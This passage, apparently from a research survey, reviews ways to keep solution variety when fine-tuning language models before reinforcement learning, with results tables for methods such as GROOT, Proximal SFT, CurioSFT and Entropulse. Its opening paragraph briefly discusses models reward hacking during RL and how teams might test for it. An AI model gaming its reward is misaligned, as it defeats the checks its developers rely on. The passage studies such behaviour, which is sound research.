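Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student in ambiguous situations instead of relying on inspection of the data. They used such tests to measure the fault, but haven't shown that a team could use them to prevent it. Khalifa and colleagues' models hardly hacked at all straight after the warm start, so a team would also need to keep testing during RL, using a check that isn't part of the reward.

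## Which changes to the warm start preserve variety?

The best-supported change is to have the model solve each training problem using several deliberately different approaches. On hard programming problems, this gave one model better coverage after RL than ordinary rejection sampling or direct RL. A second model did about as well with or without it. Changing the SFT loss so that the model imitates more cautiously has also raised scores after RL, but only on single-turn tasks. There is less evidence from multi-turn agents, and it concerns alternating fine-tuning with RL.

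### Asking for different approaches

When a model samples independently, most of its attempts use the same approach. Suppose it tries approach A 95% of the time and approach B 5% of the time, and that A works in 2% of attempts and B in 30%. Two independent attempts produce 0.07 successes on average. One attempt with each approach produces 0.32, nearly all of them using B. Asking for different approaches therefore changes which solutions appear within a task, unlike difficulty balancing, which changes how many successes each task contributes.

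Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, tested two ways of sampling more varied solutions. In Verbalized Sampling, the model lists several approaches to a problem and estimates how likely each one is. In GROOT, it draws a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm to use and then which data structure, and picks different paths through the tree. Each approach then goes into a separate prompt as a hidden instruction, and the model is supposed to write a full solution without mentioning it. The researchers discarded answers that mentioned the instruction, kept the remaining ones that passed the tests, and trained the model on them with only the original problem in the prompt.

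Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated all of its own training data from 1,833 programming tasks, each of which it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four attempts per task, it solved 42 tasks using independent sampling and 155 using GROOT. The resulting training sets were tiny, with 44 correct solutions from independent sampling, 220 from GROOT and 194 from Verbalized Sampling.

RL was run three times from each start. The algorithm, MaxRL, divides each reward by the group's average reward, so one success in ten attempts counts five times as much as each success in a group where half the attempts succeed. The table shows pass@64 on test problems that the original model solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

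| Warm start | Held-out benchmarks, before RL | Held-out benchmarks, after RL | Same source as training, before RL | Same source as training, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 11.4% | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary rejection sampling | 5.2% | 10.9% | 19.8% | 36.6% |
| GROOT | 15.5% | 18.0% | 30.5% | 39.0% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 17.5% | 16.0% | 30.2% | 37.8% |

The ordinary warm start clearly helped on problems from the same source as the training set, and asking for different approaches added only one to two points more. On the two held-out benchmarks, the ordinary warm start was no better than none, while both diverse methods scored much higher. More independent sampling, with 64 attempts per problem at a higher temperature, didn't close the gap, and the score after RL was 11.9%.

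The advantage largely disappears if the model gets only one attempt. Across all the held-out problems, including easy ones, pass@1 after RL was 22.1% for GROOT, 22.5% for both Verbalized Sampling and ordinary rejection sampling, and 21.3% for direct RL. The methods are therefore most useful to someone who can check many attempts or who plans further RL on hard problems.

Variety may not be the only cause of the improvement. Before RL, the share of answers to training problems that ran past an 8,000-token limit was 28% for the model trained with GROOT and 33% for the one trained with Verbalized Sampling, but only 3% for the one trained with ordinary rejection sampling. Longer reasoning alone can help a model solve more hard problems, and Gurung and colleagues did not compare training sets with solutions of equal length.

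For the second model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, the changes mainly sped up RL. The model reached a pass@8 of 40% on validation problems after 28 RL steps when the warm start used Verbalized Sampling and 48 when it used GROOT, compared with 64 after ordinary rejection sampling and 68 with direct RL. On the hard held-out problems, all four finished between 30.3% and 33.6%, and ordinary rejection sampling came within 0.3 points of the best.

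### Why wrong solutions can help

Gurung and colleagues also trained Qwen only on solutions that failed the tests. Before RL, the model trained on failed solutions from GROOT had a held-out pass@64 of 12.8%, and the one trained on failed solutions from Verbalized Sampling had 14.8%, compared with 7.9% for the best set of correct solutions from independent sampling with 64 attempts. After RL, these two models scored 14.2% and 13.4%, respectively, still above ordinary rejection sampling but below models trained on correct solutions from the same methods.

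The earlier formula for deleted instructions may explain this. Almost every attempt at problems this hard fails, so removing the successes leaves the data nearly unfiltered. Training on that data pulls the model towards the hidden approaches even though the attempts failed, whereas training on nearly unfiltered attempts at the original prompt should change the model little.

The other results fit this account. Training on failed solutions from four ordinary attempts per problem left pass@64 almost unchanged before RL, at 5.5%. That set was about as large as the failed sets from the diverse methods, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. But a failed agent run may contain 50 turns of repeated commands. Imitating those would be far more harmful than imitating a failed program, which usually still contains a sensible plan.

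Fine-tuning on the student's own diverse solutions also gave better results on the hard held-out problems than fine-tuning on ordinary samples from a much larger teacher, Qwen3-235B. With a 16,000-token limit and before any RL, the teacher's data gave 13.4%, while the student's data gave 20.1% with GROOT and 22.8% with Verbalized Sampling. All three scored about 40% on problems from the same source as the training set.

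Having the teacher write the diverse solutions lowered Qwen's held-out scores to just under 18%. The same change raised Nemotron's scores from about 20% to 26% or 27%, using a 120B teacher. Whether a teacher helps therefore depends on which teacher and student are paired. These comparisons stopped before RL.

### Changing the reasoning in the data

For some problems, software can turn an existing solution into a different one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, convert a worked solution to a school mathematics problem into a formula, rewrite it using an algebraic rule and check that the value is unchanged. A language model then turns the new formula back into words. If three boxes each hold four red pens and five blue ones, one solution computes the total as 3 × (4 + 5) and another as 3 × 4 + 3 × 5. For logic puzzles, they rewrite or reorder the premises,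 which leads a theorem prover to a different proof.

They fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, then ran the same GRPO training. These are the average accuracies of the three models after RL.

| Fine-tuning data | School mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own answers | 77.4% | 71.0% |
| Ordinary rejection sampling | 75.6% | 69.4% |
| Paraphrases by a stronger model | 77.5% | 70.1% |
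| Equivalent solutions | 78.8% | 73.1% |

Equivalent solutions beat ordinary rejection sampling by 3.2 points in mathematics and 3.7 in logic. In mathematics, however, both Qwen models scored less than 0.1 points higher with equivalent solutions than with the dataset's own solutions, although that set was smaller. Run-to-run variation could also be large, since the 1.5B model with up to five solutions per problem scored 76.95% in the main comparison and 75.06% in a test of how many solutions to use.

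Liu and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and did not test direct RL. Their method would be hard to use for agents because changing the order of actions changes what the environment returns. An agent that runs the tests before editing a file sees different output from one that edits first, so engineers would have to rerun each rewritten trajectory.

In *Tailored Primitive Initialization Is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the student's mistakes to vary the warm-start data. After the student attempts some problems, the teacher, DeepSeek-V3, reads three wrong attempts and one right one and writes an instruction for avoiding similar errors. The teacher then solves problems while following one of 25 such instructions, chosen at random. The student trains on 8,000 of these solutions before RL.

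The researchers tested four small Llama and Qwen models on synthetic school mathematics and on puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. This warm start gave the best results after RL except with the 0.5B Qwen model on mathematics, where a set built around four hand-picked reasoning habits did slightly better. Increasing the number of instructions from four to 25, with the amount of data fixed, raised a 1B model's score after RL. Solutions generated by fixed rules were always correct but prepared the models poorly for RL.

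Yao and colleagues also found that a policy can have high entropy without much useful variety. On the puzzles, two other warm starts kept entropy high during RL but earned less reward, perhaps because the models were varying their wording more than their strategy. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature helped at first, but at 1.6 the teacher's solutions were so poor that the student scored near zero even after RL. The researchers leave agents to future work. Like Liu and colleagues, they report no RL run without a warm start, so their results compare kinds of warm start but don't show whether the models needed one.

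### Limiting each update

On-policy distillation and critique training move away from fixed demonstrations by using the student's own attempts. Proximal SFT keeps the fixed demonstrations and changes how strongly the model learns from them. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, adapt the clipping used in PPO. For each demonstrated token, let

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})},$$

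where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a recent copy of the model. Training then maximises

$$\min(\rho_i,\; 1+\epsilon),$$

usually with $\epsilon = 0.28$. The gradient is $\rho_i\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})$ while the ratio is at most $1+\epsilon$, and zero above that.

A token that starts at 10% stops receiving updates of its own once it passes 12.8%, until the next refresh of the copy. At that pace, it needs about seven copies to reach 50%, and a token that starts at 0.1% needs about 26. The limit therefore mostly slows the imitation of unlikely tokens. It never applies to a token already above 78%, because even reaching 100% would increase its probability by less than 28%. Over many updates, the model can still become as confident as it would under ordinary SFT.

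Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19% to 23% on the 2024 AIME competition when the copy was refreshed regularly, compared with 13.0% when the copy never changed. The tokens that hit the limit were often words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning.

Over about ten passes through the mathematics data, entropy fell noticeably after each pass with ordinary SFT but changed smoothly with Proximal SFT. Entropy also stayed higher during RL when the warm start used Proximal SFT. Proximal SFT scored slightly lower than ordinary SFT before RL and slightly higher after it.

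| Model and warm start | Mathematics before RL | Mathematics after RL | Other tasks after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary SFT | 48.0% | 52.4% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Proximal SFT | 47.0% | 53.3% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary SFT | 36.8% | 40.5% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Proximal SFT | 35.9% | 41.8% | 62.0% |

Proximal SFT improves on ordinary SFT by only about one point in mathematics. The gains on other tasks are larger, mostly because ordinary SFT damaged the models' ability to follow instructions and RL didn't repair it. After RL, the Llama model scored 32% on an instruction-following test with ordinary SFT and 71% with Proximal SFT. Agents have to obey rules about their tools, so following instructions better could matter more for them than a point in mathematics.

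Zhu and colleagues included direct RL in one experiment, where they trained a vision-language model on geometry problems with diagrams. Direct RL reached 49.4%, ordinary SFT followed by RL reached 48.9%, and Proximal SFT followed by RL reached 50.6%.

### Softening what the model imitates

Adding an entropy bonus to keep a model varied raises the probability of bad tokens as well as good ones. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, found that the bonus slightly lowered mathematics scores. It also made the model less reliable on names, numbers and other facts, where often only one continuation is right.

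Their alternative, CurioSFT, trains the model partly towards a softened version of itself. A slowly updated copy supplies probabilities $\pi_\phi$, and a temperature $\tau$ above 1 evens them out:

$$\tilde{\pi}(v)=\frac{\pi_\phi(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u \pi_\phi(u)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1.5, an 80:20 choice between two tokens becomes about 72:28. The ranking stays the same, so a token that the model considers absurd remains unlikely. The loss for each token adds a penalty for differing from the softened copy:

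$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\pi_\theta(y_i)+\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i)-\log\tilde{\pi}(y_i)\big)^2.$$

The temperature depends on how uncertain the copy already is. If its entropy at a token is $H$, CurioSFT aims to raise it by

$$\Delta = \frac{0.5}{1+e^{-2(H-1.2)}}$$

nats, within temperature limits of 1.1 and 1.5. The target is an increase of 0.05 nats where entropy is 0.05, and 0.42 nats where it is 2. A choice between two ways to start a proof therefore gets much more encouragement than the next digit of a sum.

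Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 46,000 problems, then ran 500 steps of GRPO. They also tested Proximal SFT and GEM, another loss that discourages overconfidence.

| Warm start | Entropy after SFT (nats) | Average score before RL | Average score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 21.2% | 47.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
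| Proximal SFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

CurioSFT finished 5.0 points above ordinary SFT. With Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 2.3 and 2.0 points.

Entropy explains only part of this ranking. GEM had the highest entropy but scored below Proximal SFT, which beat ordinary SFT by 3.1 points with almost the same entropy as ordinary SFT. Ordinary SFT also left the model with twice its original entropy, although Wang and colleagues justify CurioSFT by arguing that SFT collapses entropy. Entropy did fall during their SFT run, but it must have risen first, which can happen when a model imitates unfamiliar text.

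Both projects applied their new losses to demonstrations from sources other than the model being trained. A model's own successes contain fewer tokens to which it assigns low probability, so Proximal SFT's limit would apply less often to them. Softening might matter more for these successes, because training would reinforce choices that were already likely, but neither project tested this.

### Returning to fine-tuning after RL

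*ComputerRL* (2025) uses SFT to restore variety that RL has removed. The researchers trained an agent to operate a desktop computer. After several hundred steps of RL, its success rate levelled off and its entropy was falling. Loosening the clipping limit slowed the fall in entropy but also slowed learning considerably. The researchers then paused RL and fine-tuned the agent on its own successful trajectories from different points in training, a step they call Entropulse. The agent's success rate stayed about the same, its entropy rose, and a second round of RL improved its performance significantly.

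Fine-tuning can raise entropy here because the data comes from several versions of the policy. Suppose an early version chose equally between a menu and a keyboard shortcut, while the latest uses the menu 95% of the time. If both methods work equally well and each version supplies half the data, 72.5% of the examples use the menu. Fine-tuning the latest policy to match that mixture raises its entropy over this choice from 0.29 to 0.85 bits. Fine-tuning it only on its own successes would leave the entropy at 0.29.

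Entropulse collects successes from a long stretch of RL and trains on them in a separate stage. The replay experiment in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* instead trained repeatedly on a few early successes, which made entropy collapse. Entropulse's benefit could come partly from relearning useful behaviour that the agent had lost, not only from wider exploration.

Between its two RL stages, Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 retrains a clean checkpoint on the RL policy's filtered samples. Restarting discards any damage that RL did to the weights, but the samples still favor the methods the RL policy uses most, and four attempts per query will often miss its rarer ones. Adding successes from earlier in RL, as Entropulse does, would make those rarer methods more common in the training data.

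*CUA-Master* (2026), another computer-use agent, goes through several rounds of fine-tuning before RL, restarting from the same base checkpoint each time to avoid drift. Each round adds new verified trajectories to those from all earlier rounds, so a strategy that disappears from the latest samples remains in the training set. Ding and colleagues also restarted their model each round, but they trained it only on the newest data and still saw progress stop. RL begins only after the last round, when the agent's progress has levelled off.

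### Comparing the changes

Gurung and colleagues measured coverage after RL. The other mathematics and logic results in the table are average accuracies, not coverage.

| Change | Result after RL | Multi-turn agents | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different approaches (Gurung and colleagues) | Much better coverage for one model, about level for another | No | About 25% more sampling per problem, and longer answers |
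| Equivalent solutions (Liu and colleagues) | 3.2 to 3.7 points above rejection sampling | No | Hand-written rules and a solver |
| Instructions based on failures (Yao and colleagues) | Best warm start in nearly every test | No | A stronger model to write the data |
| Proximal SFT (Zhu and colleagues) | About 1 point above ordinary SFT, or 3 in Wang and colleagues' test | No | 5% more time per update, and possibly more updates |
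| CurioSFT (Wang and colleagues) | 2.0 to 5.0 points above ordinary SFT | No | 25% more time per update |
| Entropulse (*ComputerRL*) | A second round of RL improved the agent further | Yes | Another SFT stage and another round of RL |
| Clean restart (Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0) | Unclear | Vision-language model for physical tasks | Retraining on a million examples, then more RL |

Asking for different approaches would add proportionally less computation for an agent than for a model that writes one answer. If four attempts at a bug take 40 turns each, one extra call to list the approaches adds less than 1% to the number of calls. The approaches might be to reproduce the bug first, inspect recent changes to the code, or trace the faulty value backwards. But the agent learns most of what it needs after it starts, so an assigned approach may not suit the task. Inspecting recent changes is useless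 if the repository has no history, and an agent that follows the instruction anyway would produce a poor demonstration. The prompt would have to let the agent abandon its assigned approach, and engineers would need to check that the kept trajectories still differed from one another.
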